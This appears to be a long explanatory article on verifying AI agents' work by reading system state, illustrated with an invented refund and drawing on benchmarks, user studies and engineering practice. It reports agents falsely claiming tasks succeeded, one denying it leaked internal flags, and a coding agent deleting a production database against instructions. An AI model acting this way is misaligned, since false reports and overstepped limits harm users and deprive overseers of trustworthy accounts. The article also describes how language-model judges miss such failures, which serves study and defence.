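# Checking AI Agents' Work Against System State: Postconditions, Idempotency, Transactions and Confirmation

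## What a state change is, and why a report of one is not enough

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It takes a request in ordinary language, then calls other programs and reads what they return until it writes a closing message. Companies use such agents to issue refunds, book flights, change account settings and deploy software. Each job produces a change in a computer system and a text describing that change. When the two differ, the person who made the request has only the text, not the change they needed.

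Checking an agent's work against system state means deciding whether a job succeeded by reading the database, file or service it should have changed, regardless of what the agent reports. Most of the methods are older than language models, because database engineers, network designers and payment companies have dealt for decades with requests that get lost, run twice or stop halfway. Agents differ from earlier callers because they generate both their requests and their reports as text, and can get either wrong.

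### Order 1042

In an invented example, order 1042 at an online shop contains a lamp and a clock. The customer asks the shop's agent to cancel the lamp, refund its $40 price to the card and send a confirmation email.

The agent has no direct access to the shop's databases. It outputs a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs (refund, order 1042, $40, original card), and a separate program executes that request. If all goes well, the call has an *effect*, a lasting change to the shop's systems or to the outside world. The *system state* is what the relevant databases, files and services hold at a given moment. Before the request, the order database lists two active items, and the payment ledger shows one charge and no refund.

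Several data stores may hold information about the same fact. For a refund, the order page may have a "refunded" field, and a support employee may have typed a note. The *system of record* is the data store treated as correct when they disagree. For the refund it is the payment ledger, and for the lamp it is the order database. The customer's sentence asks for three effects in at least three places, so checking one place does not confirm the effects in the others.

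### Four events behind one sentence

In ordinary speech "the refund went through" covers four different events:

1. The agent's closing message states that the shop has refunded $40. This is the *completion claim*.
2. The agent called the refund service.
3. The refund service sent back an *acknowledgement*, a reply that reports that it has received or carried out the request.
4. The payment ledger holds a $40 refund against order 1042.

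The customer asked for the ledger entry. Everything else on the list can happen without it.

A completion claim needs no call behind it. The model generates its closing message from the text it has before it: the instructions, the customer's request, the earlier tool results. Conversations about refunds often end with a sentence about a completed refund, and the model can output that sentence whether or not a refund call came first. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the case of an airline agent whose message announces a $686 refund to the customer's card while the database has no record of one. Advani's term for such a mismatch is *false success*. It also turns up where agents write no closing prose at all. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated shopping, payment and music apps, the agent ends by setting a status field, and Advani describes agents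 that read transactions or payment cards several times over, change nothing, and then set the field to "success". (How often this happens varies widely between models and settings.)

A call can also fail to produce a refund. The agent may have sent it with order number 1024, the service may have rejected it because the shop's refund period had ended, or the network may have dropped it. In each case, someone who searches the agent's log will still find a refund call.

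Acknowledgements are harder to distrust because they come from the service that does the work, but they may confirm only that the service received the request. A refund service may queue the request and immediately return a success code, and an hour later the program that processes the queue may find that the card account no longer exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes another possibility, partial execution, in which a compound operation applies only some of its effects but still returns the web's standard success code. The shop's order service could mark the lamp as "cancelled, refunded" and return that code even though its write to the payment ledger had failed.

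Mansoor and colleagues put the matter formally. They describe a tool call as a tuple (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*), where *a* is the action, *r* the response that the agent receives, *S* the true state of the world before the call and *S′* the true state after it. A tool is atomic, in their definition, if and only if

*r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*),

which means that the response reflects the change of state exactly. For an atomic refund tool, reading the reply would be as good as reading the ledger. The trouble is that the reply reaches the agent through one channel (the response channel) while the action changes the world through another (the effect channel), and a fault can strike either of them alone. Mansoor and colleagues injected such faults into a simulated environment. Their work is evidence about what agents do when the channels diverge, and it gives no estimate of how often real payment services behave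 this way.

The tuple does not include the agent's completion claim, *c*, which is one step further from the ledger than the response is. For *c* to be a reliable sign of *S′*, the response must match the change and the claim must match the response. A better model can improve only the second match. A change can also happen without the agent learning of it. If the response is lost on its way back, the ledger may hold the refund while the agent has no sign of it, and an agent that then tries again may pay the customer twice.

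### Why people who delegate need the state

People hand over a task like this one because they want something in the world to change. In *Cognitive Engineering*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1986) defined a goal as "the state the person wishes to achieve". His account of how people use machines centers on two gaps between that state and the machine. To cross the *gulf of execution*, from the goal to the system, the person must form an intention, work out a sequence of actions and carry it out. The *gulf of evaluation* runs from the system back to the goal, and the person crosses it by perceiving what the system displays, interpreting it and comparing the interpretation with the original goal.

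*The Psychology of Everyday Actions*, a chapter of Norman's later book, illustrates both with a filing cabinet whose drawer would not open. Evaluation was easy at first. He released the catch and pulled the handle, nothing moved, and he knew he had failed. Then he tried twisting and pulling, and he could not tell from the cabinet whether he was getting closer.

An agent bridges nearly all of the gulf of execution, so the customer of order 1042 need not know that a refund service exists. The gulf of evaluation remains, and probably widens, because the customer has seen none of the steps. Norman also observed that delay makes evaluation harder, since people forget the details of what they intended and did. His example was a refrigerator that needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment. A refund that takes several days to appear on a card statement is hard to evaluate for the same reason.

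The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen reached a similar conclusion from the history of interfaces in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023). For about sixty years, people gave computers one command at a time, checking the result and adjusting after each one. With generative AI, they state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the machine. Nielsen saw a benefit in this, but he also noted that people who do not know how something was done can find it harder to correct. His later essay *Intent by Discovery* argues that users used to know what had happened because they had performed each step themselves. With agents they lose this knowledge, so evaluating the work becomes the bottleneck even though carrying it out takes little effort.

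Nielsen's best-known design rule, visibility of system status, is that "Users must always know what the system is doing" (Nielsen, 2025, *The 10 Usability Heuristics in Cartoons*). Nielsen Norman Group's poster *Visibility of System Status* explains that people who know the current status can learn the outcome of their earlier interactions and decide what to do next. With an agent, though, "the system" could mean the agent or the system it acts on. A line on the screen that reads "Processing refund... done" shows the agent's status. This satisfies the rule as worded, but the customer still doesn't know what the ledger holds, and so can't tell whether there is anything left to do.

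A false "done" is worse than an admitted failure. If the agent reports that it could not make a refund, the customer is annoyed, phones the shop, and probably has the money within the week. If the agent reports that the refund is complete, the customer has no reason to phone, the shop has no open case, and the error lasts until someone happens to read a card statement. Advani argues that the same is true of customer service generally, because a crash, a refusal or a handover to a human prompts someone to act, while a false success looks like a resolved case. Advani reasons about these consequences but did not measure how long such errors last or what they cost.

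A completion claim is informative only to the extent that it varies with the actual outcome. Two of the agent designs in AppWorld set their status field to "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, and Advani excluded them from the analysis because a constant field carries no information. A closing message that is always positive has the same defect, but readers are less likely to notice it.

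### What studies of users add

Norman and Nielsen base their argument on analysis and design experience, not on experiments with agents. Studies of people using agents are recent and mostly small, and they test the argument only indirectly.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a series of studies of how people verify what an agent has done. In one, twelve participants saw a finished task with summaries of the agent's trace (the record of its steps) and judged whether its answer to a question was correct. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by pointing to the "reasonable" process the agent had followed. So people can accept a plausible account of the steps in place of a check of the result. The same is probably true of refunds, but this small study of question answering did not test that.

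In the *ReUseIt* (2025) user study of agents that operate websites, one participant wanted to see confirmation of what the agent said it had done. Others asked for a running transcript or live commentary. The paper also reports that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its own behaviour. Each of these findings comes from one or two participants, so they show that such reactions exist but little about how common they are. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns of the opposite danger, that optimistic descriptions of an agent's performance lead people to verify less or stop altogether. It bases this on earlier research on automation and did not test it.

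Some evidence suggests that outcomes are not all that matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as flight booking and online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected trust and joint performance. The paper's own survey asks whether automating an activity would reduce the value or fulfilment people get from doing it themselves. Few people would feel that loss with refunds, but for activities where they would, a correct end state is only part of what they want.

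It also matters whether the agent stayed within what the user authorised. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students complete five daily tasks with a general-purpose agent, and was designed to separate dissatisfaction with the output from dissatisfaction with an agent that went beyond what the student authorised. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also examines whether agents use their authority as users expect. For order 1042, checking the outcome covers much of this concern if the outcome includes what should stay the same. The result is bad if the agent makes the requested $40 refund but cancels the clock along with the lamp.

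The agent's prose is still useful for what the ledger cannot contain. If both items in the order were lamps, the agent would have to ask which one to cancel, because the database could not show which one the customer meant. Nielsen calls the best clarifying question "the smallest intervention that prevents the largest mistake". Explanations help when the agent had a choice, such as between a card refund and faster store credit, because the customer can then object to the reason as well as the result. Telling the customer that the refund service did not reply, and that the refund may or may not exist, is more useful than confidently claiming either. People differ in how much explanation they want. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that some users regarded agents as "thought partners" and others as tools for execution, and the first group wants the reasoning as part of what the agent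 delivers.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark described a closely related problem that they called careful file transfer, which means moving a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file and passes it to the network, which carries it in packets to a program on B that writes it to disk. The disk on A may return wrong data, or the software may make a mistake while copying the file between areas of memory. A processor may have a momentary fault, the network may lose or alter packets, and either computer may crash halfway.

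A perfectly reliable network would protect the file only in transit, so Saltzer and colleagues put the check at the end. The system stores the original file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents differ. After the transfer, B reads the copy *back from its own disk*, computes its checksum and sends that to A. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two checksums match. Otherwise, it can start again.

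"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a real case at MIT. A network there verified a checksum on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, and programmers who knew this assumed that their data was safe. But the data was unprotected while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and the source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly. Every hop passed its check even though files were being damaged, and their owners ended up comparing them by hand with old printed listings.

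The paper applies the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement to the sender for each message it delivered. This was of little use to applications, because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had *acted* on the message. They needed an acknowledgement that meant "I did it", which only the target application could give. For the refund, the target application is the payment system. The agent sits between it and the customer, roughly where the faulty gateway sat, so the agent's closing message is not the acknowledgement needed.

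The final comparison is necessary however reliable the intermediate steps are, because each step can guard only against its own faults, while the final comparison catches faults whatever their origin. Saltzer and colleagues mention bank audits, which uncover a withdrawal from the wrong account as well as coordination errors deep in the database software. Reading the ledger for order 1042 would likewise expose an invented claim, a mistyped order number or a failed write.

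How reliable to make the intermediate steps then depends on whether the retries avoided justify the effort. Suppose a network loses one packet in a hundred, independently of the others. A file of *n* packets arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, so a program that can only resend the entire file needs 1/0.99ⁿ attempts on average. That is about 2.7 attempts for 100 packets and more than 23,000 for 1,000 packets. Some effort to make the network more reliable is plainly worthwhile, but it only makes the transfer faster, and the program still needs the checksum at the end to tell whether the file is correct. Similarly, better models and more dependable services raise the share of refunds that pass the ledger check at the first attempt, but the shop still needs the check. These improvements are arguably worth more to the shop than a good network is to a file transfer, because a second refund costs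 $40, while a second copy of a file does no harm.

Saltzer and colleagues call their principle "not an absolute rule" and warn that identifying the ends takes care. The customer's end of a refund is the balance on the card, which the shop cannot read. The shop can check its own end, the payment ledger, but that check doesn't cover the bank's part of the refund. Refunds are also harder to check than file transfers, where a program can compare the copy with the original file. No one has a copy of the correct ledger for order 1042, so someone has to write down what it should contain.

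## How often agents report changes that did not happen

False successes are easiest to count in benchmarks, because the designers specify the correct system state for every task in advance. Advani used tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A second language model plays the customer, and at the end a program compares the system's final state with the specified one. Many of the tasks, such as refunds, flight changes and account edits, resemble order 1042.

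The company Sierra publishes graded runs of the benchmark on a public leaderboard. Advani collected 9,876 of them, from eight model families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent claimed in its closing message that the job was done. In 753, it admitted that it could not finish, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The other 361 closing messages were ambiguous.

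| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False claims, as a share of all completion claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

(Advani's text also gives a range of 44–52% for airline and retail. The figures in the table fit the total of 616 better.)

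### From failures to claims

The last column of the table, which is not in Advani's paper, estimates how often a completion claim is false. This is the figure that matters to a customer, who reads "your refund has been processed" without knowing whether the run failed. If every successful run also ended in a completion claim, which is a reasonable assumption for customer service, the eight model families made 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 claims, and 616 of those, about 7%, were false. Counting all the ambiguous messages as claims too would raise the figure to 977 of 9,123, or about 11%.

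More generally, let *p* be the share of tasks an agent completes and *f* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. The share of its claims that are false is then

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On tau2-bench, *p* was about 0.82 and *f* about 0.36. If the same agents were given harder work and completed only half of it, with *f* unchanged, 26% of their completion claims would be false. A shop that tests its agent on easy refunds and then gives it disputed ones should therefore expect its completion messages to become less trustworthy, even if the agent is no more likely to report a failed task as complete.

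Advani found that *f* ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The two Anthropic models were at about 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at about 40–50%. Because *f* only describes how a model behaves once it has failed, a model with a high *f* that seldom fails can still send fewer false messages than a model with a lower *f* that fails often.

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld with the two agent designs that did not always report success. Of their failed runs with an explicit status, the agents reported "success" in 1,425 of 1,879, or 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, so the figure is mostly of historical interest. According to the paper's appendix, these two designs reported "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false, which shows how unreliable such reports can be when agents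 fail often.

Surprisingly, the share of failures reported as successes was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and fell to 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success seem to have stopped early, making 23 calls on average compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. The share was also lower for shopping tasks on AppWorld's Amazon (65.2%) than for music tasks on its Spotify (94.5%). Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires placing an order or making a payment. If so, the share may also be lower for refunds, although 65% is still high.

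### What the labels can and cannot bear

The AppWorld labels come from a database field, but the tau2-bench labels depend on interpreting prose. Advani checked the closing message of each failed run against two lists of text patterns. One list covered assertions, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set", and the other covered admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failure counted as a false success if the message matched the first list and not the second.

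To test this, human annotators read 200 of the failed runs in full and classified them before seeing the automatic labels. Their classifications matched the labels in 91.5% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect). That is good agreement, but the sample excluded the ambiguous class, which is a fifth of all failures.

A run can also be labeled a false success when the agent's message is true, because the benchmark grades the whole task while the patterns match only the wording of one message. Suppose the shop's agent refunds the $40, forgets to cancel the lamp, and writes "Your refund has been processed." The run counts as a false success because the task failed and the message matches the first list, even though the refund went through. The label still has some use here, since the customer has been misled about the job as a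 whole, but the count of 616 should not be taken as the number of invented refunds.

The telecom figure needs even more caution. Only 15 of 442 failures in that domain were false successes, but the simulated customer there can also inspect and change the state, for instance by checking whether the phone works again. This may explain the low count, since an agent is less able to claim the problem is fixed when the customer can reply that there is still no signal, but the figure alone does not establish this.

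Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark and differs from the others in many other ways. Failed device troubleshooting, for example, may be more likely than a failed refund to end in a handover to a technician, which the second pattern list catches. A proper test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with a customer who can look up the booking and once with a customer who cannot. Until someone does that, the telecom result is little more than a reason to try giving customers a view of the ledger.

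### Why language-model judges missed it

Companies often monitor agents with a *judge*, a second language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on about 300 tau2-bench runs, with five prompts, and measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

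The best score was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani deleted the agent's closing message from the record. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.576. GPT-4o scored close to 0.5 under every prompt. Telling the judge to go through a checklist or examine the run turn by turn made little difference, and neither did giving it the benchmark's own specification of the task, which the agent never saw.

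This is probably because the judges trusted the agents' tone. The three judges for which Advani measured the effect rated runs that ended in assertive language 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than runs that ended in an admission, whatever the actual outcome. All the judges tended to rate failures that the agent admitted as worse than failures it did not admit. A shop that used such a judge to find problem cases would send its staff to the refunds that the agent had already admitted it could not make.

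Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but a very good judge could also score this low. The AppWorld test set contained false successes and honest failures but no true successes, so a perfect judge asked whether the agent completed its task would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The tau2-bench comparison is better evidence of the judges' ability because it included true successes.

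There is some evidence that judges do better with narrower questions. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three agents on 12 office, customer-service and web tasks. Their judge answered specific yes-or-no questions about the record, such as whether an email contained an API key, and could generally tell when an agent claimed success without having made the necessary calls. One agent sent a new employee a welcome email which said the staff handbook was attached. The judge found no attachment in the inputs of the email call and marked the criterion as failed. An agent's tone is less likely to sway a judge who is asked "Was there an attachment?" than one who is asked "Did the agent complete the task?" However, Baek and colleagues based their finding about the judge on reading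 a sample of runs, and did not measure it against Advani's baseline.

### A cheap filter

A much simpler program outperformed Advani's judges. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and passes the weighted counts to a standard statistical classifier trained on labelled examples. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data and took roughly a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

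Suppose the shop's agent sends 1,000 completion messages a week and 70 of them are false, as the overall tau2-bench rate would imply. Staff have time to check 100. In Advani's results, the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of cases. At that rate, the staff's list would include about 50 of the 70 false messages and about 50 refunds that went through. The other 20 customers would not be told that their refunds had failed. If the best judge chose the 100 cases instead, staff would find only 13% of the false successes, or about nine. Doubling the list to 200 would raise the classifier's share to 89%, but staff would then check more than two false alarms for each real case.

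To test whether the classifier had only relearned the pattern lists that produced its labels, Advani trained it on everything except the closing message. On a random split of the runs, AUROC hardly changed (0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone). But the classifier does depend on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail, or the reverse, AUROC fell below 0.7. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simpler version back up to about 0.8. A shop would have to label such examples by checking its records.

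The shop could instead check the ledger every time, since one query would show whether the entry for a $40 refund exists. The classifier is useful where reading the state takes a lot of work or where nobody has worked out what to query. Advani also recommends direct checks against the environment when the stakes are high.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies have successors, which may make fewer false reports. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two current coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks in which the agent controls a robot arm, such as setting up dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The agent has to decide for itself when it is finished, because reaching the goal does not end an episode. A separate program uses the logged physical movements to determine whether the agent was right.

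Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes with a completion claim, and Codex 70.9%. Of all completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false. Robot tasks are very different from updating payment ledgers, and cameras give a noisier view of the world than database queries do. Still, these are among the strongest models available, and after a failure they claimed success more often than most of the older models did on tau2-bench.

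An experiment with the robot's controls shows again that the share of failures reported as successes can mislead. In 90 episodes where Claude Code commanded one movement at a time, it failed 38 times and claimed success in 27 of those cases (71.1%). In another 90, where it could write short programs that combined movements with camera checks, it made only 19 false claims, but they were a larger share (86.4%) of its 22 failures.

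Developers have started to measure related behaviour before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a wide range of such tests. In one, according to a secondary account, the model must summarise a ready-made transcript of a coding job containing failures that a user would probably overlook, such as failed tests or features that were never built. The model reportedly left the failures out 3.7% of the time. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, judged that honesty had improved, especially in agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card covers a broader class of deceptive behaviours and counts unnecessary requests for confirmation among them.

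The 3.7% is encouraging if it is right, but it covers a narrower question than Advani's, because the evidence of failure was in the transcript and the model only had to report it. If the refund service has wrongly acknowledged a refund, the transcript shows no failure, so even an honest summary will be false.

### How a false report comes about

Baek and colleagues describe one run in enough detail to follow what went wrong. An agent was booking flights through a web browser on a test site called SkyTour. It could see a page only by requesting a snapshot, a text description of what the browser was showing.

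The agent reached the payment page and clicked "Pay". The tool's reply included advice to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a dialog saying the payment had been completed, although no tool output contained one. After another step, the browser was still on the payment page with the "Pay" button showing. The agent clicked again, waited again without taking a snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two entries in a real Google calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that everything was booked.

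The calendar entries make this worse than a false statement alone. Someone checking later whether the flights were booked might well look in the calendar and mistake the entries for independent confirmation, though they come from the same unverified claim. The shop would have a similar problem if its agent wrote "refunded" in the notes on order 1042 and a support employee relied on that note a week later.

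In another of these cases, the agent denied something it had done. A refund agent recognised that it must not show a customer the internal risk flags on their profile, but included them in a message to the customer anyway. It then reported that it had informed the customer without revealing the flags.

An agent can also achieve the right state and then undo it. An independent developer asked a browser agent running on Llama-3.3-70B to log in to a practice website. The agent entered the username and password, clicked the login button and was logged in. It correctly noted that the "Logout" link indicated a successful login, but then clicked that link. The page changed back, and the agent reported that the *login* link indicated a successful login. A check made just after the agent logged in would have missed this error. It happened in 34 of 89 runs, though the rate varied widely between sessions,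 and nobody else has repeated the test.

The agent may also have sent the customer's email to an address it made up. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a group of Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. A "sent" folder would have shown the undelivered messages too.

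### Two losses in July 2025

Two incidents outside the laboratory drew wide attention in the summer of 2025. Both are known mainly from the accounts of the people affected.

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move a small project's files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that does not exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file the agent "moved" therefore overwrote the one before it, and nearly all of the files were lost. Listing the parent folder's contents after the first command would have shown that the new folder was missing before any files were lost.

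In the other case, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it as he went. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When he asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back.

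False reports about state can be pessimistic. In Lemkin's case, the agent admitted the deletion but wrongly said the data could not be restored. A user who believed it would have given up on a recoverable database.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Halstead and Westover describe a type of request that frequently led o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to claim it had done work beyond its capabilities, such as carrying out a long algorithm exactly as written. They argue that OpenAI's training could predictably produce this behavior, but they have not confirmed it. They also set out rival hypotheses and experiments that might distinguish between the explanations.

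Advani's results suggest two ways training could have this effect, although the study did not examine training. If developers score practice runs with a language-model judge that scores confident endings higher, the agent learns to end confidently. Scoring by system state avoids that problem, but on tau2-bench a failed run earns zero whether the agent admits the failure or hides it, so training on that score alone would not reward the admission.

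More reasoning does not necessarily prevent false reports of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons step by step before it answers, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's data. In those runs, it tended to reason that the action should have worked and then move on to informing the customer. This is one model on one benchmark, but it fits the SkyTour booking, where the agent described the page that should have followed a click on "Pay".

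Misreading tool output may also lead agents to report changes that did not happen. This seems to have happened with Gupta's missing folder, but it doesn't explain the booking well, because the agent never requested any output to misread.

The simplest cause is that the agent does not look at the result before it reports. In RUIBench, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without observing again after its last action, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims this way. Looking is not always enough, as the AppWorld agents that kept rereading payment records show. In RUIBench, the agent had often already received evidence of its failure. When Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge the final camera images that the agent had received, the judge correctly classified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as failures. For Codex, the judge was the same underlying model, starting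 with an empty context.

So the model could often identify the failure when asked about it directly, but missed it at the end of its own long run. Perhaps the record of its earlier steps, which all seemed to lead towards success, biases how it interprets the result. Or perhaps the direct question makes the difference. The experiment changes both at once, so its results can't separate their effects.

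Bai and colleagues tried adding automatic checks after each grasp and placement, so the agent could see whether the movement had succeeded. The share of failures that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% to 81.2% with the checks, and to 75.0% when the system also retried failed movements. These percentages are based on very few episodes. In 60 episodes per condition, the agent made 14 false claims without the checks, 13 with them, and 15 with checks and retries, so the checks had little if any effect. They covered single movements, and an agent can place every domino where it meant to but still space them too far apart to knock each other over. Similarly, the shop's agent could not learn from a correct refund service reply that the lamp is still on the order.

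## Writing the outcome as a condition that a program can test

A program can decide whether the agent handled order 1042 correctly only if someone has stated the correct outcome in terms of database records. Programmers have had a notation for this since 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed axioms and rules for proving what a program does. In today's notation, the central formula is

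{*P*} *C* {*Q*}

where *C* is a piece of program and *P* and *Q* are true-or-false conditions on the state. It means that if *P* holds before *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. *P* is the *precondition* and *Q* the *postcondition*. For the refund, *P* could be that order 1042 has a card charge of which at least $40 is still refundable, and *Q* that the ledger holds the $40 refund.

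Hoare wanted proofs, which cover every run of *C* in advance. An agent has no fixed *C*, because the model generates its calls as it goes and may generate different ones next time. A program can still test *P* before the first call and *Q* after the last, but the result holds only for that run.

Bertrand Meyer later used the same pair of conditions to divide responsibility between parts of a program, which he called design by contract. The tutorial for Eiffel, the programming language he built around this approach, illustrates it with a contract between a homeowner, the client, and a telephone company, the supplier. The client must meet the precondition, which protects the supplier, and in return the supplier must meet the postcondition. In the shop, the agent is the client and the refund service is the supplier. If the agent requests a $40 refund on an order that cost $25, the agent is at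 fault and the service may refuse. If the request was valid but the ledger has no refund, the service is at fault. By logging which condition failed, the shop can see whether to investigate the agent or the service.

A postcondition covers only what must change, so a program that refunded the $40 and then deleted every other order would satisfy it. A *frame condition* specifies what must stay the same. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) defines a correct agent run as one that makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. Frame conditions are awkward to write because the list of things that should stay the same is nearly endless. Listing the changes the task may make, and treating any other change as a violation, is usually easier.

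### The condition for order 1042

Let *S* be the state just before the agent starts and *S′* the state after it finishes. The shop's *state check*, a program that reads both, could test five things:

1. In *S′*, the lamp has the status "cancelled".
2. The payment ledger in *S′* holds exactly one refund for order 1042 that was not there in *S*. Its amount is $40.00 and it goes to the card that paid for the order.
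3. The mail service's log holds exactly one new confirmation, sent to the address that the customer had on file in *S*.
4. The clock's entry in the order is identical in *S* and *S′*.
5. Nothing else in the customer's account differs, apart from an agreed list of fields such as timestamps.

Items 1 to 3 are the postcondition, and items 4 and 5 are the frame condition. If *R* and *R′* are the sets of refunds on the order before and after the agent acts, the count condition in item 2 is |*R′* ∖ *R*| = 1. The frame condition also requires *R* ⊆ *R′*, because the agent should not delete an old refund.

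The condition could be shortened, most obviously to "a refund exists for this order". The table shows how three versions handle some outcomes that the customer would not accept.

| What happened | "A refund exists" | "A $40 refund exists" | Item 2 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded $4 | passes | fails | fails |
| The agent refunded $40 twice | passes | passes | fails |
| The agent did nothing, but the shop had refunded $40 on the order last month | passes | passes | fails |
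| The agent refunded $40 correctly and cancelled the clock too | passes | passes | passes |

Only the frame condition catches the cancelled clock. The check also needs a snapshot from before the task, because the final ledger alone can't show whether this run produced the refund or it was already there from last month. Creation times would help, but only if the check has the task's start time, which is itself a small snapshot. The snapshot is also the safer source for expected values. If the agent changes the customer's email address by mistake and the check looks up the address afterwards, it will compare the wrong address with itself and pass.

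Even careful people can leave part of the required outcome out of a postcondition. Mansoor and colleagues warn that a test for the existence of a record will pass when a service has completed only part of an operation. Yet one of their own tasks is to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, and the postcondition they print for it requires only an active status and an activation date. Their experiments count duplicate actions as a separate measure, so a developer who copied only the postcondition would not detect a second welcome message.

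Item 5 is harder to test in a working shop because other customers are buying lamps while the agent handles order 1042, so two snapshots of the whole database will always differ. Limiting the comparison to one customer's account solves this but misses a refund that the agent sent to somebody else's order. It is probably better to give each agent run its own login and have the databases record which login made each change. The check can then examine every change the run made.

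### Software that works from a declared state

Some software takes a condition on state as its input and does whatever is necessary to make it true. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs on clusters of computers, works this way. An engineer submits a record with a *spec*, which declares what should exist, such as three running copies of the shop's web server. The same record has a *status*, where Kubernetes reports what it has observed, for instance two running copies. A program known as a controller then repeats a short loop:

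1. Read the spec and observe the actual state.
2. Work out the difference. Here, one copy is missing.
3. Act on the difference by requesting one more copy.
4. Start again.

Engineers call this *reconciliation*. The loop doesn't rely on acknowledgements. If the request for the third copy gets lost, the next pass finds two copies and requests another. If a copy crashes a week later, the loop replaces it in the same way.

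But the status can be out of date. Suppose the engineer changes the spec from version 2.1 of the web server to version 2.2. For a moment the status still shows three copies ready, but those copies run version 2.1. An agent that reads the status then will report that the release is complete before it has begun.

Kubernetes uses two numbers to show whether a status reflects the latest request. Every change to the spec raises a counter called *generation*, and the controller copies the generation it last processed into the status as *observedGeneration*. If generation is 8 and observedGeneration is 7, the status describes the previous request. Matching numbers show only that the controller has read the new spec, so the postcondition for the release must also require three available copies of version 2.2 and no remaining copies of 2.1. The "refunded" field on the shop's order page has no such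 number, so the check can't match it to a particular request.

Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, computes the same kind of difference, but only when somebody runs it. It reads files that describe the servers, databases and network settings an engineer wants, looks up the current settings of the resources it manages, and prints a plan of what it would create, change or destroy. After applying the plan, the engineer can generate another. If the new plan lists no changes, the observed state matches the declared state.

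The plan also serves as part of a frame condition. An engineer who wants a bigger disk can see before applying the plan that Terraform would destroy a database. But Terraform compares only the declared settings of the resources it manages. Some changes force it to destroy a resource and create a new one, and a new database can match every declared setting while holding none of the old data.

Cancelling the lamp order fits this form. The shop can declare the status "cancelled", and setting it twice does no harm. Delivery addresses, access rights and software versions also fit.

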